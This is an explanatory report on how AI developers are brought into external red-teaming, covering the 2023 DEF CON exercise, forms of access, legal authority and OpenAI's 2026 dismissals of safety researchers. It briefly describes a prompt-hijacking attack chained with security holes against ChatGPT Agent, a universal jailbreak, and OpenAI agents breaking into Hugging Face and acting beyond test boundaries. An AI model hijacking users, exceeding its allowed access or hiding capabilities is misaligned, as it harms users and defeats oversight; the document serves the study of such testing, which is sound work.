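# Getting AI developers to take part in external red-teaming, and who can commit them to it

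## What external red-teaming asks of an AI developer

External red-teaming is adversarial testing of an AI system by people who do not work for the company that trained it. They might try to coax a chatbot into explaining how to culture a pathogen, or hijack an AI agent (a model that operates software on a user's behalf) and turn it against that user. Their usual targets are large language models from a small group of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Testers do some of this work on products that anyone can buy. But a test can change a release only if it happens beforehand, when only the company has access to the model, so in most cases the company decides whether the test happens.

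The term "red-teaming" comes from military and computer security, where a red team plays the enemy against its own side. Its meaning has narrowed in AI. Researchers from CSET (2024), a policy institute at Georgetown University, went to that year's DEF CON, the annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, and found that people there mostly used "AI red-teaming" to mean attacking a language model through its prompts. They used a different term for breaking into the software around the model, which is what most security professionals would understand by red-teaming. Two people can therefore agree to a red-teaming exercise while expecting different kinds of testing.

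A good attack can cross that boundary. In July 2025 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and uses a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two security holes that at first looked useless because other protections stood in the way. The team then combined them with a hijacking attack on the AI itself, which worked about half the time. This let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day.

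Benchmarking, auditing and bug bounties are similar to red-teaming, but each requires something different from the company. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which allows comparison between models. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the model answers questions without anyone attacking it. In an audit, reviewers check the company's safety claims against evidence, much of it confidential. The closest examples so far are the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw that fits published rules. The bounty that OpenAI opened in 2023 covered security holes in its products but not jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

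OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also distinguishes red-teaming from "subject-matter expert probing", in which specialists try realistic tasks of their own on a model and score how much it helped them. Red-teamers target particular safeguards. The same biologist could do both in a week, but expert probing tests how much the model can help, while red-teaming tests how easily someone can get that help out of it.

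### Why the developer has to agree

Anyone with an account can start attacking a released model, but the company can withdraw access from a user who seems to have broken its terms of use. Anthropic did this to OpenAI in August 2025, over a possible breach during the training of GPT models, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report. (That same month the two companies published safety tests of each other's models.) The dispute was not about red-teaming, but a company can cut off a red-teamer's access in the same way.

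Automated bans are a more common obstacle, because a competent red-teamer looks like the people the bans are meant to stop. When the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI turned off its account-banning system for the testers. Late in that work, the testers had to trigger many moderation flags to find an attack that beat the whole system. On an ordinary account, those flags would probably have led to a ban before the research produced anything.

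Rate limits, which cap how many queries an account may send, hinder red-teaming because testers have to run the same prompt many times. A language model's output is partly random, so one bad answer doesn't show how often the model fails.

None of this gives testers access to what only the company holds. They can't sign up for a public account to use an unreleased model or a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. Testers want the helpful-only version because when a model refuses, they can't tell whether it could have answered. Internal records, such as logs of what a model did during training, are even harder to get. The list of evaluations on METR's website shows how much depends on the company's consent. Three entries are labeled "no company involvement", and all three concern DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese models whose weights (the numbers that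 make up a trained model) anyone can download. Every entry for an OpenAI or Anthropic model is a partnership.

### What the company hands over, and what it risks

A developer can take part in external red-teaming through a public event on released models, paid or invited expert testing, government testing before release, or embedded evaluators. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside the company with access to some of its systems, records and staff. These options are listed roughly in order of how much the developer gives up, from least to most. The order is only rough because a developer can provide the same helpful-only model under a private contract or a government one.

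For a public red-teaming event, the company supplies little that its customers don't already have. It issues access keys that let the organisers' software query the model, pays for the computing, and assigns someone to read the results. The AI Village, the community that runs DEF CON's AI programme, held the best-known event of this kind in 2023, where a crowd attacked several developers' models. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that designs public red-teaming exercises, was one of its partners.

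The 2024 event was smaller and had stricter rules. Participants attacked a single model, and a "flaw" meant behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document in which a developer describes how a model should behave. They also had to show that their prompt was statistically likely to produce the bad output. According to CSET, judges worked through the weekend evaluating every report by hand. Such an event puts few trade secrets at risk and doesn't hold up a launch, so the company mainly risks bad press. Requiring statistical evidence, as the 2024 event did, reduces that risk because a screenshot of one bad output doesn't count as a finding.

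Invited experts get more access, and get it earlier. More than 100 outside red-teamers worked on snapshots of GPT-4o before its 2024 release, according to OpenAI's entry in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside organisations early checkpoints (versions of a model saved during development), some of its own test results and, for work on cyber and biological risks, versions with and without safeguards. Several groups could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to look for signs that it was hiding what it could do. Access to the chain of thought matters to groups like Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers and supervisors.

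External red-teaming also takes staff time. When OpenAI asked outsiders to review its worst-case tests on its open-weight model, gpt-oss, the two sides spent several weeks exchanging data, methods and recommendations, and OpenAI then had to explain in writing which suggestions it had rejected. OpenAI also offers to compensate all its outside assessors with money or free use of its models, whatever they find. Some assessors decline payment. METR takes no fee for its risk assessments, though it accepts free model access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes METR's admission that this access gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

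The company's main concern at this stage is secrecy. According to contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and need written approval before they publish. Until a model is public, its outputs and anything assessors discover by using it count as OpenAI's confidential information. These terms are hard to accept for outsiders who think of the findings as their own work.

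A developer may also have to delay its release. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to evaluate its Astra model, and that it received four. Four working weeks is a long time for a company to hold a finished product, so the gap is understandable, but SecureBio had to cut the scope of its assessment.

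Legal exposure is harder to estimate. Tests of the worst a model could do use lowered safeguards, and the model's activity can extend outside the test environment. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models' activity went beyond the intended boundaries. If such an incident harms a third party, the developer and the tester will both need legal advice on who is liable.

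Government testers ask for much the same models, plus more of the company's staff time. UK AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models for the British government. Between May and August 2025, it received non-public prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, helpful-only models, the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor other models. OpenAI engineers met the testers about once a week and built custom configurations for them. The testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. This account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in describing the collaboration favorably, but its list of what it provided is specific enough to serve as a guide to what such testing requires.

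The American counterpart has changed its name twice. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) linked the change to the Trump administration's preference for innovation. In September 2026 an executive order directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their writing, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. NIST's website now lists the centre as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its agreements with developers are still voluntary.

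When CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part. As a result, more people learn a company's secrets, and the company has chosen few of them.

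It also means that an official body may find something embarrassing just before a launch. UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed this. But UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded, the public had only OpenAI's word for it. This served OpenAI poorly even on selfish grounds, because it bore the embarrassment of the finding without getting official confirmation of the fix.

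Embedded evaluators get closest to the company's daily work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems since October 2026, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering model checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics such as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, consider that access well short of an employee's.

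Letting outsiders read internal records creates a new kind of risk for a developer. Outsiders with only a checkpoint can report that a model misbehaved, but internal records also let them report that staff knew. Developers also worry more about leaks. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. It gives METR no access to customer data, model architecture or legally privileged material. The exclusion of privileged material suggests that Anthropic's lawyers had considered how an evaluator's notes might help someone suing the company.

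A company can agree to any of these forms and still give testers too little to work with. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the word. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Yet some testers have had months of weekly meetings and custom-built models, while others got four days. What turns a company's interest into access that testers can use?

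## How developers were brought into the 2023 DEF CON exercise

In August 2023, eight companies let attendees at DEF CON attack their language models for a weekend. Just over six months earlier, the organisers had decided to cancel the event because no company was interested. Most of the public record of what changed comes from AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, written by Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village in 2018. He wrote it less than a year after ChatGPT's release, while his memory was fresh, but he was describing an event he had helped organise. Others involved spoke mainly about the event itself, and some of what they said conflicts with his account.

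### The idea and the loss of interest

The exercise grew out of a demonstration table at DEF CON 30, in August 2022, where Cattell showed visitors how to break two image generators, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion. To expose the models' biases, he displayed a thousand generated pictures of "surgeons" and a thousand of "nurses". When a visitor tried to repeat this with the prompt "good nurses", Latent Diffusion produced images unfit for a workplace. Cattell came to think the biggest risk of generative AI was that an innocent request could produce something harmful.

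Ari Herbert-Voss, who had been OpenAI's first AI red-teamer, and Stella Biderman, who had red-teamed the first release of Stable Diffusion for Stability AI, encouraged Cattell. Both thought that DEF CON's hackers would examine generative models more broadly. Cattell saw that the hard part would be getting a firm commitment from the companies, which had little experience working with outside security researchers.

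Cattell went for advice to Beau Woods, who had built a lab at DEF CON where hackers could examine medical devices. Woods had learned how to bring the devices' wary makers to a hacker convention, and he gave Cattell all his notes and documents. Unlike in the device lab, participants in the AI event would be trying to make a product generate material that could itself hurt people. The organisers therefore planned from the first weeks for coordinated disclosure, in which the company learns of a flaw before the public does. They also chose to run the event on secured laptops, so that participants would be less tempted to ignore that process.

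The event also needed DEF CON's permission, since deliberately making a model produce hate speech would break the convention's code of conduct. The organisers sent DEF CON testimony from AI red-teamers and a paper that Anthropic released at the end of August 2022. DEF CON told them to come back once some companies had agreed to take part. This was reasonable, since DEF CON would share the blame if the event went wrong, but it meant the organisers had to ask companies to commit to an event that DEF CON had not yet agreed to host.

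A few companies showed some interest that autumn. OpenAI then released ChatGPT at the end of November, and people immediately began looking for ways past its safeguards. Thousands of tweets and dozens of articles described harmful things it had produced, and nobody had warned OpenAI first. Other companies had the same experience when they released their own models. According to Cattell, no company was interested after that, even when the organisers began by offering to coordinate disclosure.

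Cattell's explanation is that the AI Village looked like part of the attack. Most of its members had worked on detecting malware, spam and intrusions, and few had jobs at the companies he needed to persuade. He also says that his friends and colleagues at those companies understood the plan, but the lawyers and communications staff did not. By the end of January 2023, the organisers had decided to cancel.

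The split is a useful clue for anyone planning a similar event, but it rests on one sentence from one organiser, Cattell, who names no company and quotes no lawyer. He could see that interest had disappeared, but his explanation depends on what he heard or guessed about conversations inside the companies. A lawyer could also have understood the plan and still objected to inviting a crowd of strangers to produce hate speech with the company's product. And companies hurrying to respond to ChatGPT may have had no staff to spare that winter.

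### The student trial at SXSW

Woods then invited Cattell to Hackers on the Hill, an event in Washington that introduces security researchers to policymakers. At the event, Cattell met Austin Carson, the founder of SeedAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for wider access to AI across the United States. Cattell described the plan to him afterwards, and Carson said he would get it done. Cattell gives Carson the most credit for making the exercise happen.

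Unlike Cattell, a mathematician who had built malware-detection models, Carson had worked in politics and government affairs. According to Stanford HAI's *Austin Carson*, a biography from the university's AI institute, he had set up and led the Washington government affairs office of the chipmaker NVIDIA, and before that had been legislative director for Representative Michael McCaul. McCaul was among the legislators Cattell met at the trial event Carson arranged, and NVIDIA was among the first companies to sign up. These connections suggest that Carson's contacts led to the meeting with McCaul and to NVIDIA's participation, though Cattell does not say so.

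Carson planned to hold a trial about six weeks later at South by Southwest (SXSW), a festival in Austin, Texas, that attracts many people who work in policy. Cattell began adapting CTFd, a platform for hacking contests, so that players could score points by making a language model misbehave. Thirty students from Houston Community College tried it on an open-source model from Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models. Because the model was open, the organisers could demonstrate the exercise without waiting for a reluctant developer to give them access.

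Volunteers from the AI Vulnerability Database, a nonprofit partner, wrote most of the challenges for the trial, and Cattell and a colleague, Will Pearce, added several the night before because there weren't enough. A bug in the platform then prevented the organisers from grading the answers. The trial therefore gave companies little reason to believe that the scoring would work, and they couldn't learn from it how their own models would perform. It did show that beginners could take part and enjoy it.

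At SXSW, Cattell also met Asad Ramzanali of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. OSTP liked the event because it fitted the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for protecting the public from harmful automated systems that the administration had published the previous autumn. Carson, another organiser, gave a similar account to the Associated Press only two months after the festival. *White House is working with hackers to 'jailbreak' ChatGPT's safeguards* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that the idea caught officials' attention at SXSW and that, according to Carson, the conversations there grew into a proposal to test language models against the Blueprint.

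Cattell writes that companies became much more interested after SXSW, where both the trial and OSTP's support began. He doesn't separate their effects, but OSTP's support probably mattered more, because a company could learn little about its own risk from the trial. The trial would still have helped employees explain the idea to colleagues, and without it OSTP might never have heard of the idea.

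At least one company, Scale AI, had agreed to take part earlier, at the end of February, before SXSW. The organisers needed access keys with the usual bans lifted and the rate limits raised, and somewhere secure to keep them. Scale supplies the human feedback that developers use in training, and it was already storing similar keys for that work. Most of the developers were its customers. Scale had less at stake than the developers, because nobody would be attacking a Scale model.

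Alexandr Wang, Scale's chief executive, told VentureBeat that his company was unbiased and not beholden to any single ecosystem. That is fair as a description of Scale's position among rival developers, but less convincing as a claim of independence from developers in general, since most of those being tested were paying Scale for other work. This relationship helped the negotiation, though, because it was easier for developers to give their keys to a supplier they already used than to trust a group of volunteers they had been avoiding since ChatGPT's release.

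Rumman Chowdhury agreed to lead the design of the challenges at about the same time. She had run Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, which held a contest at the AI Village in 2021 that rewarded people for finding bias in an algorithm. She had lost that job when Elon Musk took over Twitter, and she co-founded Humane Intelligence in 2023. She organised the exercise with Cattell and Carson.

### From interest to a White House announcement

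By the end of March the organisers had a platform, a challenge designer and OSTP's support, but still no firm agreement from any developer. The White House's involvement had made companies interested, but Cattell says it was also part of the reason they had not yet committed. He writes that an event the White House would announce needed approval from the highest levels of each company, not just its red team's agreement.

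The companies then agreed in close succession, around the time of the RSA Conference, a large security industry gathering held in San Francisco in late April. Cattell doesn't say which company agreed first, what finally persuaded it, or whether anyone settled terms at the conference itself, so the conference may have played no part in the agreements. By the end of the talks, the plan had gained two conditions. Participants would not know whose model they were attacking, and disclosure would wait until six months after the event.

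DEF CON had earlier asked for some companies to join before it would consider the idea. A little over a week after the White House became involved, the organisers told the convention that the exercise would be far bigger than they had imagined, and DEF CON's staff redrew the room layout to make space. The exercise now had White House backing, and the organisers had about three months left to build it.

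On the evening of 3 May, a senior official told reporters by telephone that major AI companies "have committed to participate" in an independent public evaluation, according to the White House transcript, *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023). A reporter asked whether the evaluation would last a single weekend or continue as companies released new products. The official called it an important first step and said more details would follow closer to the event.

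The public announcement came the next day, in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023). It named Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI as participants, with Scale AI supplying the platform, and described their decision as an "independent commitment". Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI that same day. The meeting can't explain every company's decision, because Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Stability AI also signed and their chief executives were not among the four. The other companies may have signed so that they would have something to offer at the meeting, which would be consistent with the timing.

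The announcement fixed the date and the list of names, but O'Brien reported on 10 May that the parties were still negotiating some of the details. Cattell revised the written plan to cover the changes agreed in what he calls the "frantic weeks" of negotiation. Chowdhury organised design meetings, which the two of them ran and which became the main point of contact with the developers' staff. The organisers also still needed to borrow 200 laptops. Google eventually provided Chromebooks and configured them at the last minute.

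Microsoft took part in the exercise but did not supply a model. In the organisers' announcement, the AI Village thanked six companies for providing models and then added "with participation from Microsoft". Cattell explains that Microsoft was on the list because it had an excellent AI red team. However, the White House listed Microsoft alongside the developers that were supplying models, and CyberScoop's *Coming to DEF CON 31* told readers that they would be able to attack Microsoft's models. A company named in this kind of announcement may therefore not be putting any of its own models up for attack.

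Meta and Cohere, a developer of language models for businesses, joined after 4 May. Meta probably signed first, since *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team*, the listing for Cattell, Carson and Chowdhury's talk at the convention, names Meta as a provider but not Cohere. *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organisers' statement published on Business Wire after the event, lists eight model providers, the original six plus Cohere and Meta. Microsoft is again listed as a participant without a model.

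On the delay, Cattell writes that the people who worked on the models at Cohere and Meta had wanted to sign on with everyone else. If he is right, willing technical staff were not enough to commit either company, much as they had not been enough elsewhere in January. He doesn't identify who held up the decision or what changed that person's mind. Seeing competitors' names in a White House announcement may have helped, but a slow contract review would fit the facts equally well.

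### Who persuaded the companies

Some accounts give the White House a larger part than Cattell does. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Red Teaming Large Language Models at DEF CON 31*, written just after the event, traces the exercise's start to an industry collaboration with the White House. Capelouto (2023), in the Semafor report *Why AI companies are turning their chatbots over to hackers*, credits the White House with securing the companies' commitments. Shivaram (2023), in *AI is biased. The White House is working with hackers*, writes, more mildly, that the White House "encouraged" them.

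Cattell's account of who had the idea is stronger. It includes names, dates and failed attempts going back to August 2022, and Carson also told O'Brien that officials discovered an existing project at SXSW. The Center offers no details to support a different origin. Someone who first heard of the exercise through the White House announcement could easily have assumed the White House had started it.

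It is less clear who secured the commitments. CNBC's *Inside the largest ever AI chatbot hack fest* (2023) credits the White House and the organisers jointly, which best fits Cattell's chronology. Officials had the means to help, as one of them said on the 3 May call that the administration was in constant contact with many AI companies. But none of these accounts describes what officials asked of any particular company in April, or whether any company agreed because of it.

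The administration described its role modestly. Alan Mislove, an OSTP official, wrote after the event that the administration had announced it in May and that OSTP had then given the organisers technical help with the design of the challenge. He didn't discuss the weeks before the announcement. The developers' commitment would have sounded less "independent" if officials had described pressing for it, but the omission doesn't show that they pressed for it.

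Carson described a smaller role for himself than Cattell did. In his written statement to the Senate, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he said SeedAI was a co-organiser that had worked with the White House to bring in and pay for hundreds of students, but he did not mention persuading the companies to take part. He argued that such exercises could spread to many more places if they centred on open-source models, as the SXSW trial had. This would also remove much of the need to negotiate with developers, though he did not present that as a reason for it.

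Chowdhury's account is the hardest to reconcile with Cattell's, in which every company lost interest. Chowdhury told CNBC that it "wasn't a lot of arm-twisting" to bring in the companies and that they were enthusiastic. The two were probably describing different periods. The refusals Cattell describes came in the two months after ChatGPT's release. Chowdhury said that the event took four months to plan, so counting back from August, planning began in April, when OSTP already supported it. She also had good reason to be generous about the companies, because she was speaking in the week of the exercise and expected to write a report with the same eight.

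Even so, she gives a reason for companies to want the event, which Cattell's story lacks. The organisers designed challenges around problems that developers already hoped to work on, such as biases that appear in different languages. Company staff told her more than once that people at rival firms rarely work together because they have no neutral place to do it. She also told Capelouto that the developers paid nothing to take part, and Capelouto concluded that they were getting a lot of testing and research for free. These benefits would have appealed most to the people who build and test models, who, by Cattell's account, were on his side all along.

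The companies said little in public about how they decided. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told O'Brien that third parties would need to assess AI systems before and after deployment, and that the field needed practice because nobody had really done this before. This is a plausible reason for Anthropic to join, and its 2022 paper had helped the organisers explain their idea. But Clark was speaking after the White House had announced Anthropic's participation, and his comments don't show whether Anthropic was one of the companies that had lost interest that winter.

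## What commits a company, and who inside it can do so

Before the 2023 DEF CON exercise, its organisers had friends at several developers but no agreement with any of the companies, and their friends' support didn't oblige those companies to do anything. Commitments to outside testing come in four grades: staff interest, an authorised pledge, a signed agreement and a legal duty. They differ in how much the company can withdraw and whose agreement it needs to do so.

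### What a company can withdraw

Staff interest means that an employee would like the company to take part. This employee is an internal sponsor, who argues for the test but may have no power to approve it. At this stage, the company can withdraw without announcing it. The sponsor may lose the argument or move to another team, and the outsider finds out when the company stops replying.

An authorised pledge is a public promise from someone entitled to speak for the company, with no contract behind it. The company can't easily deny the promise afterwards, but it still controls the timing, the depth of access and the choice of testers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic had promised. Almost four weeks later OpenAI was still "actively finalizing contracts", according to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted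 Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). It signed on 16 November, but Mowshowitz considers the access less than Altman had promised. If he is right, the evaluators had no contract under which to complain about the shortfall.

A company's published safety policy is also a pledge, but a more detailed one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the company can rewrite it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed, so outsiders who rely on the policy can see when a commitment is removed, but they have no say in the decision.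 Five versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

A signed agreement sets the terms for access, confidentiality, publication and duration. Breaking it can have legal consequences, depending on its wording, but the company keeps any powers the agreement reserves for it. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published make the agreement's terms confidential, so a tester who thinks the company has broken a clause may not be free to publish that clause.

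The November agreements show that much can remain undecided after signing. Apollo Research, which is putting six people inside OpenAI for four months, says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions. OpenAI can't ask for this just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. OpenAI describes its work with METR in less firm terms, saying it "intends" to conduct two assessments and has only "preliminarily agreed" to one of them.

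A legal duty is the only commitment that a company can't withdraw by itself, though the company can challenge the law in court, lobby against it or stop selling where it applies. Few legal duties concern outside testing, and American developers' agreements with the government's testing centre are voluntary.

### Why a researcher's yes usually binds nobody

A company can act only through people, so the law has rules for deciding whose acts count as the company's. These rules form the law of agency, in which the company is the "principal" and the person acting for it is the "agent". California's Civil Code is a useful source for them because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there, though the parties to a contract may choose another jurisdiction's law.

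Section 2316 of the code defines actual authority as the authority a principal intentionally gives an agent, or intentionally or carelessly lets the agent believe he has. Section 2317 defines ostensible authority as the authority a principal intentionally or carelessly causes or allows an outsider to believe the agent has. Most courts outside California call this apparent authority.

Under both definitions, the belief has to come from something the company did or failed to do, so a researcher can't create authority by claiming it. Under Section 2334, outsiders who rely on ostensible authority must also have acted in good faith and with ordinary care, and have taken on a liability or parted with something of value because of their belief.

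Suppose a developer's red-team lead tells the organisers of a hacking event, "Count us in." Her employer has probably authorised her to run tests and talk to other researchers, but probably not to lend out an unreleased model, so she lacks actual authority to do that. Her job title on the company's website might reasonably lead the organisers to believe that she can arrange a small test of a public product. It gives them much less reason to believe that she can hand over a model without safeguards, especially if they know that developers normally require a non-disclosure agreement. Organisers taking ordinary care would ask her who can sign for the company.

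The company's past conduct can change the answer. If it had let the red-team lead approve ten earlier tests by email and had honoured every approval, it would struggle to argue that she lacked the authority to approve the eleventh. A company can also adopt an unauthorised promise afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. An executive who learns of the arrangement and tells the organisers to go ahead has probably committed the company, even if the red-team lead had no authority to agree to it.

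Even if the organisers won this argument, they would rarely get access to the model. If they had hired a hall because of the promise, a court might award them the cost of the hall, but it would be much less likely to order the company to give outsiders access to a valuable trade secret. Anyone planning a test should therefore use the researcher's agreement to reach the people who can commit the company.

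### Speaking for a company and signing for it

The people who announce an agreement may not be the ones who made it. In May 2026 the US testing centre, CAISI, reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* quotes Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, on the benefits of testing, but does not identify who signed for any of the three companies. Crampton may have signed for Microsoft, led the negotiations or only made the public statement. An outsider can learn from her quotation that she speaks for Microsoft on this subject, but not whom to send a contract to.

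Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information that rests on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An engineer's remark to an evaluator therefore does not become the company's official position. This gives OpenAI a good deal of control over what Apollo publishes, but it may also make engineers more willing to talk, since they don't have to worry that a casual answer will appear as a corporate admission.

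### What the companies have written down

Anthropic's policy is most specific about outside review of its Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months to explain the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing. Company experts draft each report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models being just as dangerous, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

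Anthropic's chief executive can't choose the outside reviewers alone. The company must consult its board and get the trust's approval. The trust can also demand a review, and it gained both powers in April 2026, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

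Unless the trust asks for an outside review, Anthropic has to arrange one only if a report covers a model that Anthropic judges able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. Reviewers must keep confidential material secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. METR published reviews of two sections of the August 2026 report, on 20 October and 5 November.

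The policy leaves more to discretion on outside red-teaming of models than on outside review of reports. Risk Reports are to include evaluations by outside parties "as appropriate", but the policy does not assign anyone to decide when they are appropriate. The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy and approves relevant decisions about development and deployment, so a large testing agreement would probably reach that officer. But the policy's governance rules do not make anyone responsible for giving an outside team access to an unreleased model.

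OpenAI's account of its external testing also does not identify who decides whether an evaluation needs deeper access or who approves publications. By default, outside assessors get models that are public or nearly ready for release. They get deeper access, such as a helpful-only model, when an evaluation needs it. Publications need written approval, but the contract excerpts refer only to approval "by OpenAI". A tester who receives that approval in an email from a researcher should check that the researcher was authorized to give it.

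Access and publication can also need separate approvals. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote private reports for the companies, which then approved what non-public information could appear in the published version. A sponsor who has secured access to the model may still need approval from the people responsible for trade secrets before the results can be published.

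### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for outside evaluators investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. The dispute over why he was dismissed shows that an employee's authority can be unclear even when the company has agreed to outside scrutiny.

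The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and its fullest account, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, begins with a disagreement over access. OpenAI's leaders had agreed to let METR investigate the attack. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak worried that METR would see too little. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team working with METR.

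METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to help read the agents' logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni was in touch with Greenblatt about something else, a proposal that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing his draft.

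On 1 September the technology news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The investigators saw that some had used disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

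OpenAI said it fired the researchers because they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, KJZZ, 2026). In its statement of 9 October, the company said it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns but did not publicly identify the information or the policies.

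Balesni says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak says the company told him orally that the reason for his dismissal was "the way I communicated with METR", and gave him nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In the post, he said he believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni also called the dismissals pretextual.

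Wang's case was different. She says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the company had given her the access for recruiting and that its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. They write that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company did object to.

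The two sides agree that the way staff communicated with an outside researcher was part of OpenAI's case for the dismissals. The spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason. Beyond that, the public evidence is mainly each side's word. Mowshowitz, who distrusts the company, concedes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it may have good legal reasons not to discuss former employees. The researchers have a strong incentive to describe what they did as authorised.

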